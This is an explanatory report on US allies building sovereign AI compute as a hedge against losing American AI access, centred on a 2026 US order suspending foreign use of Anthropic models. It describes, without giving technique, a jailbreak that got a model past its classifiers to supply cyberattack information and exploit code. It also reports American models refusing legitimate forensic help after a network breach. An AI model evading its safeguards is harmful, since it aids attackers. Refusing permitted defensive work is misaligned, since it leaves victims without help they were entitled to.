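# Sovereign AI compute among US allies as a hedge against American unreliability

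## What is sovereign AI compute, and who controls AI chips today?

Sovereign AI compute is AI computing capacity that a government can keep using on its own terms, even if a foreign state or supplier objects. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the data centres that house them. Since 2024, many American allies have put public money into such capacity. "Ally" in this debate covers both treaty partners such as Japan and close partners without a treaty, such as India and the Gulf states. Most of them are hedging, which means keeping their relationship with Washington while paying for a fallback in case it fails.

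Whether the fallback would work depends heavily on who designs the chips and who runs the data centers, and both are usually American companies.

### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. Training is the search for good values for the parameters. A computer repeatedly feeds the model more text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone sends a question, the computer runs it through the parameters again for each fragment of the answer.

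Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. AI chips have thousands of cores that do these multiplications in parallel, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts their advantage over ordinary processors at several orders of magnitude. Even so, if a training run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations and a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 per second, one chip would need about 8,000 years. A hundred thousand chips would need about a month, provided they can swap results fast enough, which is why developers like to put them in one very large site.

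Inference takes little computation per answer, but the demand never stops, and models that reason at length or work for hours as agents use far more computation per task than a chatbot does. So a country that wants AI in its hospitals and tax offices needs a lot of chips even if it never trains a model. Losing inference capacity interrupts those services the same day, whereas a government that can no longer buy chips for training still has the models it already holds.

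### The supply chain, layer by layer

American companies dominate AI chip design. Nvidia leads, followed by AMD and Broadcom, and Google and Amazon have their own chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. China's best-known alternative is Huawei. The summaries in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put its 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, a share that could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

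**Fabrication.** Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan and, well behind it, Samsung in South Korea do most of this work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all the computing power behind notable AI models runs on chips made by one Taiwanese foundry. A finished AI chip also needs advanced memory, which comes from Micron in the United States and from Asian makers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require. Although some subsidised American plants have begun production, fabrication is still the layer where American firms are weakest and American allies strongest, but Washington has considerable influence over it.

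**Data centres.** Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their spending explains much of this lead. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters at some $670 billion for 2026 alone, about 2% of US GDP.

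**Cloud software.** This layer sits between the building and the customer. It rents out chips by the hour, controls who may log in, stores the data and installs the updates, so the company that operates it has day-to-day command of the hardware. The leading firms are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 57% of the world's hyperscale data centre capacity, according to figures from Synergy Research in TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. (That figure covers all kinds of computing, AI included.)

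**Models.** A dashboard that Poleg built on Epoch AI's database of notable models attributes almost all the estimated computation behind frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, to the United States and China. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Dependence is easiest to escape at this layer because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A ministry with its own copy can keep using the model even if the developer shuts down its service.

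Five layers is a simplification. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium. The report compares that map with 117 policy documents, mostly from governments. About a third of the references in those documents were to four elements, including public subsidy and data-hosting rules, and a third of the elements were never mentioned. Governments tend to plan for the visible parts of the chain, such as language models and investment totals, and to overlook the packaging and networking hardware those parts need to work. Brookings (2026) also found concentrated choke points throughout the chain, from minerals and energy to applications.

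### Three meanings of "sovereign"

Ministers and vendors use "sovereign" to mean at least three different things. A data centre may be called sovereign because it stands on national territory, because a national company owns it, or because it can keep running without the consent of any foreign government or supplier. Only the last of these matches the definition at the top, and it is by far the hardest to achieve and also the hardest to check from a press release.

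Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, offer a way of measuring the problem. They ask about a country at three levels:

- **Territory:** how much AI compute is inside its borders?
- **Provider:** what is the nationality of the companies that own the data centres?
- **Accelerator:** what is the nationality of the vendors whose AI chips, or accelerators, fill those data centres?

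They applied the scheme to nine public cloud companies with roughly 70% of the world market and found that a country can look sovereign at one level and dependent at another. Their sample leaves out state supercomputers and AI developers' private clusters, so it covers only compute that is available to rent.

The territory and provider levels closely match the first two meanings of "sovereign". The accelerator level matches the consent test less closely. A data centre might need someone's permission to keep running because its chips come from a foreign vendor, but also because it relies on foreign cloud software or a foreign maintenance contract.

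A data centre outside Frankfurt that Microsoft owned and filled with Nvidia chips would pass the territory test, because it would stand on German soil under the jurisdiction of German courts. It would fail the consent test because Microsoft answers to American law. If Washington ordered the company to stop serving a German ministry, the service might go down despite Berlin's objections. If a German firm bought the building and replaced Microsoft's software with its own, that would fix the problem at the provider level, since the German government could give orders to the new operator. But the chips would still be Nvidia's, and the next batch would still be subject to American export controls, the legal limits on sending a technology abroad. The chips already installed would probably keep working for years. Dependence on a foreign operator can therefore do harm within hours, while dependence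 on a foreign chip designer does harm more slowly, as the hardware ages and nobody will sell a replacement.

A company's nationality is therefore only a clue about control. Liu and Turobov found that Swiss-headquartered firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Swiss territory hosts only one, and that Vietnamese firms hold one while Vietnamese territory hosts four. In their view, neither kind of link by itself shows that the government controls anything.

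Very few countries pass the stricter tests. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* quotes researchers who required a data centre to be on national territory and run by a domestic cloud company. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Most of the chips in the data centres studied were Nvidia's, so even those European countries depend on an American designer and, mostly, on Taiwanese factories.

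A state still benefits from having compute on its territory, because it can inspect, tax and regulate what is inside its borders. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes how governments have come to see locally hosted compute as a way to govern AI itself. Hosting also has drawbacks, chiefly its use of energy, water and land. Some governments may reasonably decide not to wait for full independence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

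Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" products that give customers more say over where data sits and who operates the machines. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concluded that these products add domestic control but often "reconfigure" the customer's dependence on foreign suppliers. That seems right, because the seller is itself the foreign supplier the customer depends on.

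### Where the world's AI compute is

The most cited statistic in this debate is that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. It dates from May 2025 and is based on the location of known advanced computing clusters. Epoch AI has since published a better source, a tracker of chip imports launched on October 27, 2026, which uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. Epoch AI reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, including every US ally.

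The slight drop from three-quarters to 72% does not mean that the American lead is shrinking. The two figures come from different methods, and the new one is a running total since 2022. A Taiwanese news report on the tracker by 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, gives the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 as 78%. (The article also mistakes Epoch AI for a University of Washington institute, so some caution about its details is in order.)

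The customs method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so researchers can track them from one place. It is least reliable when traders conceal shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute into China through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

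Lists of individual data centres are even less complete. Liang reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) that the more than 60 sites on Epoch AI's July 2026 list were equivalent to only about 27% of deployed AI compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The choice of unit also matters, especially for China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, puts China at about 11% of world AI compute by electrical power but only 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the United States at 67%, by power, of the AI-oriented data centre capacity it could identify for 2024. It projects an American share of 73% in 2030, with China at 2.5 gigawatts.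 Europe 2031's figures imply that China already has more than 3 gigawatts, so the study probably misses many Chinese sites and overstates the American share.

The allies have little AI compute on any of these measures. Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. They found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

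Those figures are for territory, the easiest of the three tests to pass. The allies do worse at the provider level, because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, including some located in other countries, and other American firms own more. At the accelerator level, almost none of the allies' compute is sovereign. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips from five designers, all American except Huawei.

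The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, a purchase equal to 5% of this year's sales would equal 2% of next year's and under 1% of the following year's. A government that buys one large cluster has a fallback, but it has to keep buying to keep its share.

A compute-concentration strategy aims to make AI safer by keeping frontier compute within one state or a few allied states, on the theory that a small group can monitor and restrain the compute it holds. Allied hedging affects such plans because Washington cannot unilaterally make a cluster safe if it cannot switch it off.

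## Why do US allies doubt their access to American AI?

Allied governments worry that Washington could cut off their access to American AI. Until the summer of 2026, they reasoned mostly by analogy. Washington had proposed rationing AI chips, withdrawn digital services from a partner at war, and threatened allies over matters unrelated to computing, but it had never cut off an ally's access to a working AI system. On June 12, 2026, it cut off access for allies and everyone else abroad, and most users did not get the models back until July 1.

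These episodes are evidence for different things, though speeches about digital sovereignty tend to group them together. Some bear on whether American officials would cut off an ally, others on whether they could, and one or two are weaker evidence than people commonly think.

### Chip quotas for most of the EU

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on advanced AI chips, in January 2025, a week before it left office. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import the chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other adversaries could get almost none. Every other country, including India, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, small orders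 did not count toward it, and approved cloud companies could build beyond it.

The cap applied to 17 EU members and exempted the other ten, without regard to alliance membership. Neutral Ireland could buy freely, while Poland, which spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than any other NATO country, could not. The cap also divided the EU's single market, so a company might face a quota in Warsaw but none in Berlin. The European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

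American officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates suggest that many chips got there. They also wanted to keep the biggest training sites in places whose security they trusted. They had no dispute with Poland itself.

The caps never bound anyone, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The department also objected, as Poland had, that the rule would have relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status.

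No ally lost access to chips because of the rule, and it is poor evidence that one would. But it gave planners two lasting reasons to worry. First, it came from an administration that valued its alliances, which suggests that the risk does not depend on who is president. Second, the US reversed its policy on who could buy chips within four months, while a large data centre takes years to plan, finance and build.

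### Ukraine, the Criminal Court and Greenland

In early March 2025, days after Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, the United States paused arms deliveries to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence. Maxar, an American satellite company, blocked Ukrainian users from imagery provided through a US government programme. The United States resumed arms deliveries and intelligence sharing on March 11, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

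The cutoff of US intelligence to Ukraine is the clearest case of Washington withdrawing a digital service from a partner to win a political concession. It is worse because Ukraine was at war and using the service to defend itself. But Ukraine has no alliance treaty with the United States and was getting the intelligence as aid, so a paying customer inside NATO could reasonably think its own position was safer. Maxar's role is the most relevant to AI, because a private company closed the accounts on its government's instruction and the users could do nothing about it.

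The facts of the second episode are less clear than most accounts suggest. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. In May, news outlets reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. European politicians widely took this as proof that Microsoft would cut off a public institution if the US government told it to.

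Microsoft denied having stopped or suspended its services to the court at any point, but acknowledged having been in touch with the court throughout the process that ended in the disconnection of the "sanctioned official". Both statements can be true, because the court kept its service while one official lost his. The public record does not show whether Microsoft closed the account or the court's own administrators did so under legal pressure. Either way, an American sanction led to one person losing his email account at an international organisation in the Netherlands. That is far less than the disconnection of an institution, let alone a state, but the court was worried enough to start replacing Microsoft's office software with a German open-source suite.

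A few weeks after the email story broke, a French Senate committee questioned Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. People often cite this testimony alongside the email case, but it concerns confidentiality, and a provider can be required to hand over data without ever interrupting its service. The testimony did show a Microsoft executive confirming that the company is subject to American law in Europe too.

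In January 2026 Trump pressed Denmark, a founding member of NATO, to give up Greenland, and threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that had taken its side. He dropped the tariff threat on January 21 after talks with NATO's secretary general. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney urged middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos that week. The Greek Courier's *From Davos to G7* (2026) reports that European officials warmly received the speech as a guide to a world in which they could no longer count on Washington.

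The Greenland dispute made American coercion of allies seem more likely, though it gave no evidence of how a cut-off would work, because no one restricted access to chips or cloud accounts. Before January 2026, a planner would have had trouble getting colleagues to take seriously a scenario in which the United States coerced a NATO member. The change matters because a fallback that costs billions is hard to justify if the risk is one in ten thousand but makes good sense if it is one in twenty.

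### The queue for Mythos

By spring the argument had moved from chips to models. On April 7, 2026, the San Francisco developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic kept it off general sale but gave selected companies and agencies access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers obtained a similar model.

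Caution of this sort is easy to defend, but it gave Americans access first. Britain did fairly well, since its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of Mythos that same month. The EU had to push for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warning that Brussels would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers over AI companies began in August. The White House left less room for foreigners by objecting to a plan that would have brought the total with access to about 120 organisations. It cited concerns about security and compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

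After a meeting with the Commission on May 29, Anthropic invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use its advanced AI security model. CPO Magazine reported that on June 2 Anthropic announced 150 new participating organisations in some 15 countries. But the EU first had to set up its own security safeguards, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* cites an ENISA official confirming that the agency did not yet have active access. Several later accounts list ENISA among the users whom the June order cut off, but it seems that ENISA lost an invitation rather than active access.

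### The order of June 12

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It published its account the same day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

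Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model to any foreign destination or any foreign national, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. The letter exempted no friendly countries, so Britain, which the Diffusion Rule had put in the most favoured group, faced the same restriction as Russia. Commerce had often used such private letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security pointed out that it had never sent one nearly this broad. Lawyers doubt that export law covers remote access to a model.

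Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's billing address and rough location don't reveal citizenship, and the order applied to a French engineer in Texas as much as to one in Lyon. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls selective enforcement impractical on a service whose customers all share the same systems. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

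Lutnick's written reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards, had prompted the fear. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events from several outlets' reports. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into giving information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials on June 11. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got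 90 minutes to comply and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if a long argument about a jailbreak ended in a formal order with a very short deadline.

The news site Semafor also reported that the US government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

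Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic ran the same tests on weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the demonstration. If that is right, foreign spies could already get for free whatever the order denied them. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter supporting its position.

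Many people suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic, which had refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had retaliated by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a decision Anthropic was fighting in court. Sacks denied any connection to that dispute. For users in London or Delhi, the motive hardly mattered, because a security concern could lead to the same thing with the next powerful model, and a feud would mean they had been exposed to a dispute they had no part in.

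### The return, and who came first

On June 26 Lutnick issued a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). More than 100 institutions benefited, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that all of them were American. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so the restrictions no longer affected only Anthropic.

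Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

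### Washington's case

The American government had a respectable case. A company that both it and Anthropic trusted had told officials that the safeguards on a three-day-old product could fail. Those safeguards were meant to prevent misuse of the most capable hacking model in existence. Officials could not have known on June 12 how far the bypass went, and according to Sacks, they had first asked for a voluntary fix. Even Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though it wants a law with clear procedures.

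The order's breadth is easier to defend than its critics acknowledge. A Russian intelligence officer who wanted Fable 5 would use an account in Frankfurt or Toronto rather than Moscow, and an exemption for allies would have left that route open for as long as the bypass worked. The officials who imposed the controls also removed them in under three weeks without demanding anything from a foreign government, whereas the Ukraine pause was meant to put pressure on Ukraine.

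The staged return is harder to justify. By June 26 the Commerce Department had evidently found a way to approve organisations one at a time and to cover their foreign staff, but it approved only American organisations. British banks and German power companies run much of the same software as American ones, and their security teams went without the tool for longer. If the first list had included a few dozen allied institutions, allies would have had much less to complain about.

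Several American critics thought the approach was self-defeating. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the embargo branded allies as adversaries while the administration wanted them to buy American AI and join Pax Silica, its technology partnership. In a letter of August 3, five senators accepted that the administration might have been answering a real threat, but warned that companies and governments that cannot predict such orders "will plan around that uncertainty", perhaps with Chinese models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They noted that the share price of one Chinese lab roughly doubled after the suspension. That rise reflects investors' expectations and is weak evidence of what any ministry did.

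### What allied governments said

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone, as eventually happened with Fable 5. British users regained access on the same day as Americans. As far as outsiders can tell, the lobbying gained nothing for Britain, the closest intelligence partner of the United States.

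Carney said in Ireland on June 14 that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that it would be a mistake to carry on without building alternatives (AP, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*, 2026). This is a better argument for hedging than the angrier ones, because it does not depend on American malice. If allies can lose a service as a side effect of a dispute between Washington and a Californian company, good relations with Washington do not guarantee their access.

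The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, repeating almost word for word what the Commission had said about the Diffusion Rule 17 months earlier. The Commission then opened talks with the White House about restoring access to the models, because it had found that an agreement with Anthropic was not enough.

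France went further than the others. On June 16 its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the country would adopt an AI model built on technology from Mistral, a French developer, and that its domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software company Palantir with a French firm. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that he said France could not rely solely on certain partners' goodwill. The Grenada Chronicle reported that President Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist", but also described the order as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. By the close of the G7 summit on June 17 he sounded more conciliatory. He agreed that frontier models must not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes, but said the answer could not be a lack of cooperation between democracies (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel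 Macron, President of the Republic*). The leaders planned a joint platform on the risks, with ministers to finish the work in September.

India is Anthropic's second-largest market. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals there for a $5 billion fund and calls to switch to open models.

The harshest language came mostly from people who were not running a government. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, warned that a nation dependent on others could be unplugged overnight. Specialists were more divided than the politicians. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that some European researchers demanded massive joint investment,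 while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy. Contracts would not have helped much in June, because Anthropic was obeying a legal order that overrode its promises to customers. Trade policy might help if it gave Washington something to lose by issuing such orders.

The governments were reacting to the precedent far more than to any damage done, and they were right to. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was cut off, and no doubt some had. But the model had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to come to depend on it, and anyone who had started using it could switch to an older Claude model or a rival's the same evening. If the order had come a year later, after thousands of organisations had built the model into their daily work,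 the harm would have been much greater. No case yet shows what a long cut-off from a deeply embedded model would do to an ally.

Allied access remained uneven after the controls ended. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, though comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the *Financial Times* finding that no lab had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 that same month, about three months after it was invited to, but did not have the newer version. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American labs. Some analysts think Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, in which case foreign institutes' requests for early access could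 look like attempts to govern American technology from abroad. But one missed test is weak evidence of a pattern. No order is known to have prompted the September decision, which Anthropic did not explain, and at about the same time OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra to test before its release.

### Allies lost models and kept their chips

A German data centre of the sort that sovereignty programmes promise, with a hundred thousand Nvidia chips, a German operator and German cloud software, would not have kept Fable 5 available to German users when everyone else lost it in June 2026. Anthropic does not release the model's parameters, so the data centre could not have run it.

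It would not have helped either if Anthropic had served German customers from inside that building, because the order applied according to users' nationality and bound the company wherever its machines were. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, which sells access to Claude from data centres in many countries, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke the two models for "all users in all regions". Amazon's European sites lost the models along with the American ones.

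A second model, either home-grown or open-weight, would have kept a German ministry working if it had already been installed and tested on those chips. A fallback therefore needs such a model as well as a national data centre. The June order exposed the lack of one, and Lecornu's announcement about Mistral came closer to meeting that need than a new building would have.

The allies had no alternative as good as Fable 5. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, which means the strongest fallback available in June came from China, the country the order was meant to keep out. According to the senators' letter, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network during a test in July, the victim used a Chinese model to investigate because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

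By contrast, no publicly known American order has disabled AI chips that an ally already owned. The US dropped the one rule that would have rationed new chip purchases for most of the EU two days before companies had to comply.

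## How could Washington cut off an ally, and what would keep running?

To cut off an ally's AI, Washington would have to order private companies to stop supplying that ally, and the damage would depend on what the ally had been buying from them. A hosted model, which runs on the supplier's machines and reaches users over the internet, could become unavailable within hours, as Fable 5 did in June. Chips already installed in a locally run data centre would probably keep working for years.

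### The legal powers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs American export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence, and it can change the rules without a vote in Congress or public comment. Its "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

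Export controls also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under American law if it is the product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that depends on American equipment. In 2020 Washington used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so an ally cannot escape the rule simply by designing its own chip. France's SiPearl, which Stanford HAI lists as a seller of "sovereign" hardware, relies on TSMC to make its processors.

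Washington could also impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat forbid Americans to deal with named people, companies or governments. Because sanctions ban the dealing itself, they reach services that export law covers poorly, such as email. Trump has used this power against the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. He also used it against Turkey, a NATO member, in October 2019, when he sanctioned its defence and energy ministries over its offensive in Syria. He lifted those sanctions nine days later.

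The CLOUD Act of 2018, which often comes up in the same discussions, requires an American provider that receives a valid warrant or court order to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The ally might never find out, but the act doesn't give Washington the power to cut anyone off.

### Hosted models and cloud services

Model suppliers can already block whole countries. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on the use of finished models, describes how OpenAI limits free access to a list of supported countries and how Amazon's cloud offers different models in different regions. An order to stop serving one named country would be much easier to obey than the June order, which depended on each user's nationality, and Americans would keep their access. Such an order would therefore harm the United States less, and allies should probably worry about it more.

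Cloud customers have more to lose than users of a model, because their data and programs are also on the supplier's machines. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and Teams accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, four days after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the accounts about a week after suspending them. The case shows how fast an American cloud company may act when it is worried about breaching sanctions, but it isn't evidence of American intentions, because the sanctions were European.

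### Updates, support and new chips

Losing software updates does harm more slowly. When the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones. A temporary licence let Google keep updating existing phones until August 2020, and they kept working after it expired. A data centre that lost Nvidia's support would likewise keep running at first, but it would be at risk once someone found a security flaw that its operators could not patch.

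Congress is considering a restriction of this kind on chipmaking machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bill that would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China. Negotiators softened an earlier version that would have banned such servicing outright. The bill targets China, but the same method would work on any customer that relies on foreign engineers to service its machines.

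Controls on new chips can take effect in days. On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in third countries, and it took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule went further than the announcement suggested, because it also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, an American treaty ally.

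BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted, and customs records on Malaysia partly support that concern. The rule requires a licence rather than banning sales, but it exempts buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. As a result, Amazon can now fill a data centre in Bangkok with chips more easily than a Thai company can. A government that wants a domestic operator for the sake of independence has to ask for permission that an American operator does not need.

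The table puts the layers in order of how soon an ally would feel a cut-off.

| Layer | Main legal power | Who would carry out the order | When the ally would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Export controls, including deemed exports; sanctions | Model developers and the clouds that resell their models | Hours |
| Cloud services | Sanctions; export controls in some cases | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Hours to days |
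| Software updates and support | Export controls; sanctions | Nvidia, cloud companies, server makers | Weeks to months |
| New chips | Export controls, including the foreign direct product rule | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, server makers | Months, when planned expansion stalls |
| Installed chips | Export controls on spares and replacements | Nvidia and server makers, by refusing to sell | Years |

Only the first row is based on an order that cut off allies. The other rows are estimates based on narrower cases and on how the technology works. They also assume that the ally's own people run the data centre. A foreign operator could lock a ministry out even if the chips still worked.

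### Why an installed chip keeps working

An AI chip can run without its maker's permission. Once an operator has installed the driver, the program that lets the computer use the chip, the whole system can run without an internet connection. The basic driver and CUDA, Nvidia's standard programming tools, do not check for a licence, but some of Nvidia's paid add-ons, such as its software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines, slow down without a current one.

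Chips do break, though, and the best public evidence of how often comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models. Meta trained the largest model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Over 54 days, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' built-in memory. Those 220 failures amount to 1.3% of the chips, or about 9% a year.

If an ally had 100,000 such chips, could buy no spares, and lost a chip for good with each failure, it would have about 91,000 working chips after one year, 75,000 after three and 62,000 after five. The cluster would shrink by half in roughly seven years.

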